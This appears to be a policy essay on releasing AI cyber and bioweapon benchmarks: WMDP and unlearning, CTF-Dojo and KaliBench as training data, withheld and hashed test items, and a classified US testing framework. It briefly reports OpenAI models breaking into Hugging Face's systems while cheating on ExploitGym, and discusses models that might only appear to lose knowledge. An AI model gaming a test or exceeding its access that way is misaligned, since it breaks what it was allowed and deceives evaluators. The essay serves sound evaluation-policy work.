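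If model A scores 30% and model B scores 50% on the same public test, B is probably stronger and the company's range is probably harder. These conclusions hold only if the public test measures a similar skill, both testers elicit the models' abilities equally well, and neither model was trained on the answers.

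## What publication could give to misuse

Christiano's case for sharing left out how published tests might help criminals. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) argues that information is highly risky only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. By this standard, a test set that repeats a public manual adds very little risk, even if it looks alarming.

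A public set of hacking tests could do harm in four ways. People could learn something dangerous from the tests or use them to train a model. Developers could make raising the score a goal, and attackers could choose a model from a ranking based on the tests.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used an evaluation set to prepare or carry out an attack. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, and no person was using its items to attack anyone. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because this kind of misuse would leave few traces. For example, Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists about 25,700 downloads of one set of questions on dangerous knowledge, but that number doesn't show why people downloaded them.

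### What WMDP's questions could teach

That set is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* so that outside researchers could measure what models know about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, since most existing tests were private. The July 2024 conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,987 about hacking, 1,273 about biology and 408 about chemistry. Anyone can still run it through the shared collection described in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*.

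To avoid publishing hazardous knowledge, the team wrote proxy questions. These test knowledge that correlates with a dangerous skill but is not itself hazardous, such as a precursor or component of the dangerous knowledge. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a trigger and a way to infect machines, and a question can cover one of these parts without explaining how to build the whole weapon.

At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. The team immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two further experts then judged whether each remaining question was sensitive. The hacking questions did not get this second check, because most of the experts' concerns were about the other two subjects. Lawyers also reviewed the set against US export controls.

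The team removed 122 biology questions as sensitive, about 7% of those it had written, and kept them as a private set. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team tried to remove the models' knowledge of biological weapons. This is fairly good evidence that the public biology questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, but the team did no such check for hacking.

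The hacking questions probably teach very little. Some are about what a particular option in a well-known security tool does, which the tool's documentation explains. Of the 2,225 hacking questions in an early version, 790 were exercises in reading code. Someone who memorises the answer to one of these learns about that piece of code, but not how to read other code.

Even in biology, where the questions are more sensitive, models that anyone can download already answer most of them correctly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, scored 86% on the biology questions and refused none of them. A person looking for these facts could ask such a model.

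However, experts who review questions one at a time can miss what the questions reveal together. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and a list of topics can be useful even if every topic on it is public. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle whose most hazardous piece is the hardest to find. For a beginner, that piece may be knowing which subjects to study. But in hacking, free courses and the ATT&CK catalogue already provide that overview, so WMDP's list of topics adds little.

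### Removing knowledge from a model

Li and colleagues intended WMDP to help reduce misuse as well as measure it. A model that refuses harmful requests still has the knowledge to answer them. Unlearning is further training meant to remove that knowledge. Researchers can use WMDP to check whether unlearning worked. The model's score on WMDP should fall to about 25%, the level of guessing, while its scores on other tests stay the same.

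The team's first method, called CUT, adjusts a model to minimise a total with two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is small when the model's internal activity on hazardous text looks like a novice's, and L_retain is small when its activity on ordinary text has hardly changed. The number α sets the weight of L_retain. The researchers applied CUT to two open-weight models and compared their scores on WMDP's hacking questions with their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with a section on computer security.

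| Test | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Yi-34B, before | Yi-34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, hacking | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

The method lowered overall MMLU scores only a little, but it lowered computer security scores much more. Yi-34B lost 38 points on ordinary security questions, more than twice what it lost on the hacking questions. A company would not want this model as an assistant for its security staff. The conference paper presents a different method, RMU, but defenders still need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

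Unlearning also fails to protect open-weight models. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on text about computing, its score on the hacking questions recovered. They therefore recommend unlearning for models that developers keep on their own servers, with the full version available to approved security professionals.

Leaving the knowledge out of the original training data works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on data without text related to biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. If developers adopt this approach, information available online will matter more, because a model that lacks the knowledge will have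 to look it up.

### What a WMDP score shows

WMDP can reduce misuse only if its score reflects dangerous knowledge, and later researchers have questioned whether it does. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines why some hacking questions were easy for a model to get right again after unlearning. The correct answer was the longest of the four options in 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack had raised the model's accuracy, and in 14% of the seven other questions. If length were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be about 25%.

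The model may therefore have regained skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of hacking. If so, the score understates how well the unlearning worked. But the evidence is thin, because there were only 28 questions and the researchers checked answer length after an AI model had examined the questions and suggested that the correct answers tended to be the most detailed.

O'Brien and colleagues had the same concern about the biology questions and made a subset that is harder to answer with shortcuts. But a model that finds the right answer without seeing the question may not be cheating. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that some models infer the missing question from the options and then solve it, which takes real knowledge. A high score from the options alone is therefore a reason to read the model's reasoning before discarding the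 question.

The multiple-choice format causes other problems. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* that results on security sets in this format, including WMDP, often change with the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into an attack. They consider a low score more informative, because a model that lacks the knowledge probably can't help much. That was reasonable for chatbots in 2024, but an agent with internet access can now look up what it doesn't know.

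The hacking part of WMDP therefore seems to add almost nothing to what a criminal can already read and to provide weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

### Tasks as training material

Tasks that an agent can run are more useful for training than exam questions, because a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. There is published evidence that such training works. Zhuo and colleagues built CTF-Dojo from 658 puzzles in a public teaching archive run by Arizona State University, and used successful attempts to train three sizes of an open-weight model. The largest then solved an average of 31.9% of the tasks in three public test sets, up from 22.0%. On Cybench alone, its score rose from 5% to 17.5%, or from two tasks to seven. The average gain of 9.9 percentage points is slightly smaller than the 11.6 that Milner and colleagues quote for the same project.

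The researchers had removed the few puzzles that overlapped with the test sets, so the model improved on tasks it had not practised. They warn that their work makes it easier to train a capable hacking agent and that people could misuse it, but they report no case of misuse.

CTF-Dojo took puzzles that were already public and made them ready to run. Zhuo and colleagues say that preparing a puzzle by hand can take an experienced person up to an hour, so a ready-made set of 658 saves at most about four months of full-time work. By the same estimate, a set of 40 tasks such as Cybench saves at most a week. Attackers with money could pay for this work, and AI can now do most of it. Training doesn't require runnable tasks either. Another project trained without them and reached 33.4% on the same three tests, although it needed about 19 times as many training examples.

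A criminal would also have little reason to train a small model on puzzles when much stronger models are free to download. AI developers are likely to be the main users of this material, and their models may then reach millions of people.

Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) designed *KaliBench* for both testing and training from the start. It has 8,504 requests in plain English, each paired with the correct command for one of the tools in Kali Linux, a free operating system for security work. Of these, 5,000 are for testing and 3,504 for training. Training raised a small model's average score from 71.7% to 79.2%, one percentage point below that of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 85 times as many parameters.

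Most of this gain disappears if the model can read the tools' documentation, so it helps attackers less than it seems to. The table shows how often the small model wrote a command that was correct in every detail.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| Request and documentation for 20 possible tools | 67.2% | 69.4% |

Giving the untrained model the documentation helped it far more than training did. The documentation is free, and KaliBench was written from it. An attacker would have to know roughly which tools to look up, but the result is still good evidence that KaliBench adds little to what was already public. KaliBench also tests single commands, not whole attacks.

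### Scores as targets

Even if nobody trains on a test's items, publishing the test can speed up progress by showing developers which changes improve a model. A team that tries twenty versions of a model can keep the one with the highest score, and a published leaderboard encourages it to do so. Hacking scores already appear in product announcements and in the news. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's ExploitGym score when it launched the model, and GLM-5.3's narrow lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym became a news story.

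Developers have a legitimate reason to want a high score on a hacking test, because companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their own software. By contrast, few developers would boast that their model was the best at designing biological weapons.

ExploitGym's 898 free, checked tasks probably help a smaller developer without security staff more than a large company. Large companies have such staff and private tests, and would improve their models' hacking skills without ExploitGym. Many smaller developers release open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. There is no good estimate of how much the public test adds to models' hacking skills. Scores on ExploitGym more than doubled within months, but models were also improving at programming in general, and no published study separates the test's effect from that general improvement.

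Developers aim for a low score on WMDP, so competition should make models safer. But a low score can also be misleading. For example, a model that had only learned to answer the questions wrongly would look safe without having lost any knowledge. Li and colleagues tested for this by training a simple classifier to read the answers from the model's internal activity after CUT. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that CUT had not just hidden the knowledge.

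### Rankings as advice to attackers

A ranking of models can help an attacker who has never seen the test items. KaliBench's results for closed models, for example, show which models answer instead of refusing, and which answer correctly.

| Model | Requests answered, of 5,000 | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4,988 | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,675 | 59.9% | 44.0% |

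The two models were about equally accurate when they answered. Almost all of the 18-point gap in the last column comes from requests that Claude Opus 5 did not answer. The KaliBench team attributes these missing answers at least partly to the safety restrictions set by the model's developer. For someone choosing a model for an attack, knowing how often each model answers is more useful than knowing how accurate its answers are.

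But an attacker could quickly find this out without the table. Given 20 similar requests each, Claude Opus 5 would leave about five unanswered on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol would probably answer them all. The requests in the table were ordinary commands for security tools, so it does not show how either model would respond to an openly criminal request.

Rankings of open-weight models may be more valuable to attackers, because testing many large models takes money and some skill. But AISI and SaferAI published their findings about GLM-5.2, evidently because they thought that defenders and governments needed to know. Keeping test items private does not stop attackers from using the rankings. Testers could prevent that only by withholding the scores, and they would then lose most of the benefits of testing.

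### The reply from security practice

Many security professionals would object that all this treats offensive tools as a danger when defenders depend on them. *Ten Thousand Cyber Labs for Training & Eval* makes this case for TarantuBench-v2, a public set of ten thousand small, AI-generated web applications, each with one deliberate weakness. The set is meant to test models and to make them better at hacking.

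The author argues that defenders have to attack their own systems to find the gaps, and that free tools help defenders more because strong attackers have the resources to build their own while the average defender doesn't. Examples of such tools include Kali Linux and Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows computers. The author would not publish everything, and distinguishes tools from "artifacts", such as previously unknown flaws and the code that exploits them.

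This line is sensible for test sets. A practice application with a planted fault is harmless because no real organisation runs it, but a working attack on a browser that millions of people have not yet updated is dangerous, even if it is also the reference solution to a test item. The line is much less clear for the models that such sets help to train, because a model that is good enough at finding unknown flaws can produce working attacks on request.

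The argument about budgets also leaves out weak attackers, because it compares strong attackers with average defenders. Free tools also help criminals who could not have built their own. Until recently, these criminals needed skill to use the tools, but an AI agent can supply much of it. The good record of older tools is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

A commenter on the post made a different objection. They agreed that AI for cybersecurity has benefits, but saw no reason to speed it up and thought the world needed more time to adapt to the abilities models already have. This is a good argument against the goal of training models, but it applies less to testing, which helps people see what they have to adapt to.

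It is unclear whether TarantuBench-v2 would speed up the work of defenders or attackers, because its author lacked the resources to check whether its scores agree with those of other tests, or whether a model trained on it improves at tasks outside the dataset. The author also warns that such a model might learn how security works in the dataset rather than in reality.

### Why the rules for software flaws may not fit

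Security researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker privately and then publish the details. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers should not assume this custom suits their field. The paper was responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because of worries about fake news. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, such as the claim that attackers would build their own model anyway.

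Shevlane and Dafoe explain why openness often works for software flaws. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates distribute it easily. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own, so they learn less from publication. Many harms from AI have no equivalent fix. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

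Hacking test sets belong to both fields. An item built on a known browser flaw resembles an ordinary disclosure, because the maker has already fixed the flaw and users can install the update. No single fix can protect against the general skill a model gains from training on thousands of tasks, so defenders have to find and repair every flaw the model could exploit, including flaws in factory equipment that its owners rarely update. The security field's custom for disclosing flaws is therefore a reasonable guide to whether an item reveals too much, but a poor one to its use as training material.

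Shevlane and Dafoe also help identify who gains from publication. Experts already know the material, and people with too little skill can't use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. AI agents probably widen this zone, because a beginner can give an agent a technical document without understanding it.

They reject the common defence of publication that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should instead ask what would happen if the whole field made the same decision. This matters for training material because each set adds little. CTF-Dojo's gains grew roughly in proportion to the amount of training data. If ten teams had each published a tenth of that data, each could truthfully have said that its part added only about one point, although together the parts would have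 added about ten.

This is the best argument against judging each hacking dataset only by what it adds to existing ones. The argument applies equally to the benefits of publication. One small dataset does little for safety, but if nobody published any, outsiders would have no way to check developers' claims.

### Hacking and biology

Li and colleagues reviewed their biology questions more strictly than their hacking questions, with good reason. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine decades after its discovery. The worst outcomes are also more severe in biology. In 2001 Australian researchers published an experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues consider the worst case, in which someone applies the idea to smallpox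 and threatens civilisation. They think publishing such a result requires much stronger reasons than usual.

Biologists can also separate some dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Li and colleagues think a model could forget the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at ordinary biology or developing treatments. But almost everything about hacking is useful to both attackers and defenders, as Yi-34B's large drop in accuracy on ordinary security questions illustrates.

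Secrecy can still be a mistake in biology. In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available. Withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm.

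In one respect, hacking information is more dangerous than information about making pathogens. A person who knows how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas one person with a computer can use a working software attack within minutes. A hacking dataset that included working attacks on unpatched systems could therefore do immediate harm, though on a smaller scale than a pandemic.

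Hacking tests are also easier than biology tests to turn into training material. A program can check within seconds whether an agent has recovered a flag, so one hacking task can provide thousands of scored attempts. A biology question has an answer key too, but no program can easily check whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. The main worry about publishing a biology test is therefore that people could learn sensitive facts from its questions. With runnable hacking tasks, the main worry is that models could become better at hacking by training on them, and an expert who reads the items one by one for sensitive facts will not detect that risk.

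## Forms of release between open and closed

A team that worries about models training on its tasks can hold back part of the set, hide the answers, or give the items only to people who apply for them. It can also keep every item private and publish only the method it used to build them. A government can go further and classify the test, which limits it to people with a security clearance.

The table compares these options with full publication. "Checking a test" here means looking for faults in its items, such as a wrong answer or a task that nobody can solve.

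| Form of release | Who can run it | Who can check it | How long it stays uncontaminated | What it withholds from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Anyone | Anyone | Until developers next collect training data from the web | Nothing |
| Part held out | Anyone for the public part, the owner for the rest | Anyone for the public part, the owner for the rest | Public part as above, the rest until it leaks | The held-out items |
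| Answers hidden | Anyone | Only people who already know the answers | Until someone works out the answers and posts them | The answers, but not the questions |
| Access on application | Approved applicants | Approved applicants | Until one of them leaks it | Everything, unless an attacker gets approval |
| Private set, published method | The owner | The owner, though anyone can assess the method | Until it leaks | The items, but not the general design |
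| Classified government test | The government | Officials with clearance | Until it leaks, which is least likely here | The items, the pass mark and possibly the results |

Secrecy is a remedy for contamination but not for saturation, as AISI's private Zero Energy range showed.

Publishing a dataset in full reveals less than the table suggests if the material was already public. Withholding old competition puzzles, for example, would inconvenience testers more than attackers. Makers of open datasets can add canary strings or enter agents in live competitions, but neither method keeps a published item secret. The other forms of release make most sense for items written specially for a test.

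### 3CB's withheld challenges

Apart Research published 11 of its 15 challenges but not the four it considered most difficult. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* says the team withheld these because attackers could use them to train agents. The team did release its scaffold, because agents using it performed only slightly better than models prompted directly.

Withholding four tasks probably does little to stop attackers. The CTF-Dojo project needed hundreds of puzzles to improve a model noticeably, and four more would hardly have changed the result. The withheld tasks are also not fully secret, because the paper describes each one in a sentence, shows GPT-4o finishing one of them, and points readers to a website where they can look through agents' runs. An attacker could reuse the ideas but would still have to build the environments.

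The four withheld challenges are also meant to detect whether later models have trained on the 11 public ones. A new model that does far better on the public challenges than on the withheld ones may have memorised them. But the withheld challenges are harder, so a model should score lower on them even if it has not trained on the public ones. Testers would have to compare the new model's gap in scores with that of older models that could not have seen the public challenges.

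Suppose the older models average 80% on the public challenges and 40% on the withheld ones, while a new model scores 95% and 40%. The gap between public and withheld scores has grown by 15 points, but each withheld challenge is worth 25 points, so a single one that happens to suit or confuse the new model could explain the change. Four challenges are too few for a reliable estimate. If a model solves two of four randomly chosen tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from about 7% to 93%.

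Withholding a random selection of items would be better for detecting memorisation, because models that had seen neither the public nor the withheld items should do about equally well on both. WMDP's private biology questions passed a check of this kind, although they were not a random sample. 3CB's withheld items could not pass such a check because the team chose them for their difficulty.

### What a public score means without the hardest items

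A model that solves all 11 public challenges could score from 73% to 100% on the full set of 15. GPT-4o solved nine of the 11, or about 82%, in the version that Inspect Evals adapted. Its score on all 15 would have been 60% if it failed all four withheld challenges and 87% if it solved them.

The withheld challenges also test different skills. By the paper's labels, only they cover four of ATT&CK's tactics: running code on a target, stealing passwords, moving between machines, and controlling compromised machines remotely. One public challenge arguably belongs under stealing passwords, but no public challenge covers the other three. Those three are central to spreading through a company's network, so a score on the public challenges is almost no evidence of whether a model could do that.

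Withholding these challenges can also affect comparisons between models. GPT-4o completed one of the four withheld challenges, which involves running code on another machine, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Results on the public challenges alone would therefore favour Claude more than results on the full set.

A low score on the public part is still informative, because a model that fails the easier tasks will probably fail the harder ones. A high score is much less informative, which is a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations because high-scoring models are the ones that might need restricting. The public part also saturates first.

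An owner who withholds the difficult tasks can partly make up for it by running new models on them and publishing the scores. However, testing a closed model normally means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so the owner needs an assurance that the developer will not train on them.

### Hashmarks: public questions with hidden answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test models on dangerous subjects without publishing the correct answers. An ordinary test on biological or cyber weapons would pair each question with its answer, so it would also serve as a guide to the subject.

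The method comes from the way websites store passwords. A careful website stores a hash, a string of characters that a cryptographic function calculates from the password, instead of the password itself. The same password always produces the same hash, but working backwards from the hash to the password is practically impossible. When someone logs in, the website hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

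Bricman's protocol has several experts and an auditor, who assembles the test:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, then hashes every answer. The question serves as the salt, extra text that goes into the calculation together with the answer. The expert sends the auditor the questions and hashes, but not the answers.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the other experts wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer those they are confident about and leave the rest blank. They hash these new answers in the same way and return them.
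3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, and any question on which their hashes differ. Matching hashes mean matching answers, so the auditor can check that the experts agree without learning what they wrote.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes. To test a model, anyone can ask it a question, hash its answer with the question as salt, and see whether the result matches.

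The salt differs for each question, so people can't prepare one table of hashed answers and use it for every question. The hash function is also deliberately slow. With one setting that Bricman suggests, a single hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary computer, so a tester with 1,000 questions would need about 17 hours, which is inconvenient but bearable.

Someone trying to guess the answers would also need a minute per guess. Trying a list of 10,000 possible answers could take a week, but a yes-or-no question would take two minutes at most, so the answers have to be obscure. They also have to be unambiguous, because changing one character produces a completely different hash, and a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Bricman's example is a question that asks for the standard name of a chemical.

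### The weaknesses Bricman discusses

Answers are easier to guess than passwords because an attacker can use a language model to guess them. A model that usually gets a question wrong may still include the right answer in its first hundred attempts, and an attacker could try its most likely answers first. Bricman replies that the aim is only to make recovering the answers harder than learning them in other ways. He adds that a model that can narrow the possibilities that far already had some of the knowledge.

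He also considers revealing only how many answers are correct. But a person could work out whether an answer was right by changing it and seeing whether the total changed.

The protocol does not protect against dishonesty. A developer can claim a low score for a dangerous model or a perfect score for a weak one, and a model may give a false answer to a question it could answer correctly. Bricman concluded that hashmarks are useful only to people who sincerely want to know what a model can do and have direct access to it. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let a developer show that a particular model achieved a particular score, but he considered the necessary tools immature.

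Attackers might also use the hashes to train a model. Bricman thinks this would be difficult, because answers get no credit for being close and every check is slow.

The last problem is that the public questions may draw attention to dangerous subjects. Hiding the answers could make people more curious, including some who just want to show that they can break the protection. Bricman suggests adding many less sensitive questions so that attackers have less attention for each one, as happens to thieves with millions of stolen passwords. But this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are about serious dangers, a model could score 90% and miss all of them, or score 10% by answering only those correctly. He thinks both cases may be extremely unlikely.

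Hidden answers would probably be more valuable in biology than in hacking, where more of the answers are already public.

### Access on application

An owner can also give the complete items to people who identify themselves and accept conditions, such as not posting the solutions. This works for any type of item, including runnable tasks. CAISI's idea of sharing only the solutions on request is a partial version of this approach.

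Approved applicants can check the items as thoroughly as if they were public. But each copy could leak, and the owner cannot take copies back. If every recipient had a 1% chance per year of leaking the set, by carelessness or on purpose, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 10% with ten recipients and about 63% with 100. The 1% rate is invented, but it illustrates why an owner may want to approve only a few people. With so few recipients, however, the owner loses much of the outside checking that justified sharing the set.

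The owner also chooses the checkers, and could turn down a researcher likely to be critical. To test one of the strongest closed models without safeguards, the applicant would also need approval from the model's developer. Public rules on who qualifies would make it harder to exclude critics, although someone would still have to apply them fairly.

An application form would probably deter casual misusers more than determined attackers. A government's hackers could apply through a real university or company, but they could also build their own tasks. Less skilled criminals would save the most effort by using ready-made material, but they would find it harder to pass as researchers.

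### CyScenarioBench: a private set with a published method

Irregular keeps all of CyScenarioBench's scenarios private to avoid contamination, but has published a working draft of its method for building them. Its staff start with a real cyber incident and identify the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. Then they build a new simulated organisation in which a model can attempt the attack.

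The benchmark has three levels, in which a model performs a single task, follows one branch of the tree, or carries out a whole campaign, choosing between several routes. The simulated organisations have internal websites, old software, configuration errors and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions. They also have simulated employees, some more cautious than others, whom the model can try to deceive. In some scenarios, the model has to extract login details from recordings of simulated meetings.

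If the employees are realistic, CyScenarioBench covers a skill that 3CB and DeepMind's challenges hardly test. Irregular says the employees' behaviour reflects what security researchers have observed in people, but the draft does not cite the research or show a conversation. Employees who were too trusting would make every model look more dangerous than it is, and employees who never gave in would make every model look less dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell whether the employees have either flaw.

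Outsiders can use the published method to judge whether the benchmark targets the right skills and what it leaves out. Irregular acknowledges three limitations that readers could not learn from a score alone: simulated companies cannot fully reproduce real ones, its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long attack are crude, and the benchmark does not yet properly cover several models working together.

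Outsiders cannot verify that the team followed the method well. The draft gives neither the number of scenarios nor any results from human experts. According to the draft, the benchmark can measure how much a model helps beginners by tracking how much less they need to know, but the calculation is not explained. When Irregular reported that GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges, readers could not check the challenges for faults. If another model solved a scenario, that would at least show that the scenario can be solved.

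The arrangement therefore depends on trust in Irregular, which works for some of the developers whose models it tests. This does not mean its results are biased, and a company that sells evaluations has good reason to protect its reputation. But an independent reviewer who could see the scenarios under a confidentiality agreement would be able to check things that readers cannot check from the published method alone.

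### The American classified process

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to create two things, one of which was a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American systems, decides whether a model has reached that threshold.

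The other was a voluntary framework for working with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official said the government had finalised the tests. The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the threshold is also classified and that the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

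The order did not classify the voluntary framework, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would receive the details. Many observers had expected to be able to read it.

According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. During the government's review, the developer would have to limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release rather than early versions.

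If the purpose is to anticipate misuse, excluding open models is a serious gap, because their release can't be reversed. The exclusion may matter less while open models trail closed ones by several months, since the government will already have tested closed models of similar ability. The government would then know what such a model can do, but it would not have examined the one that criminals can download.

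By late August the NSA had a key role in the testing programme. Its deputy director did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

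### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government refused to release them despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

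The document is dated 31 July, so the framework seems to have met its deadline. One exemption the government cited for it covers classified information, which suggests that officials now treat at least part of the framework as classified, although the order had not required that.

There is less public evidence about the benchmark itself. Protect Democracy's narrowed request covered the framework, the companies' terms and the legal authority, but not test items. The main evidence that the tests are ready is the unnamed official's statement. No published result shows which models the government has tested or how they performed.

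### What classification gains and loses

Classification could let the NSA base test items on attack methods and unpatched flaws that no public or commercial set could safely include. It could also keep the threshold secret, so developers couldn't adjust a model to score just below it.

The same secrecy makes it hard for developers to plan. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

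Keeping a benchmark's results secret is probably a greater loss than keeping its items secret. AISI also keeps its ranges private, but it publishes scores and describes the test conditions. It disclosed the configuration error that had made Zero Energy easier than intended, so readers could correct their view of the result. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar fault, people outside the government might never find out. A government can also keep a test private without classifying it. In July 2026, for example, the standards agency NIST announced a platform that would grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

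The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, while government officials keep the final decision. Candidates include centres run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, which already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

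These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, so they would have no stake in whether a particular model is covered. But they already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The proposal would add time and cost to a review that lasts at most 30 days. It would probably still be worth adopting, because a second group of experts could find broken items without the government having to make any items public.
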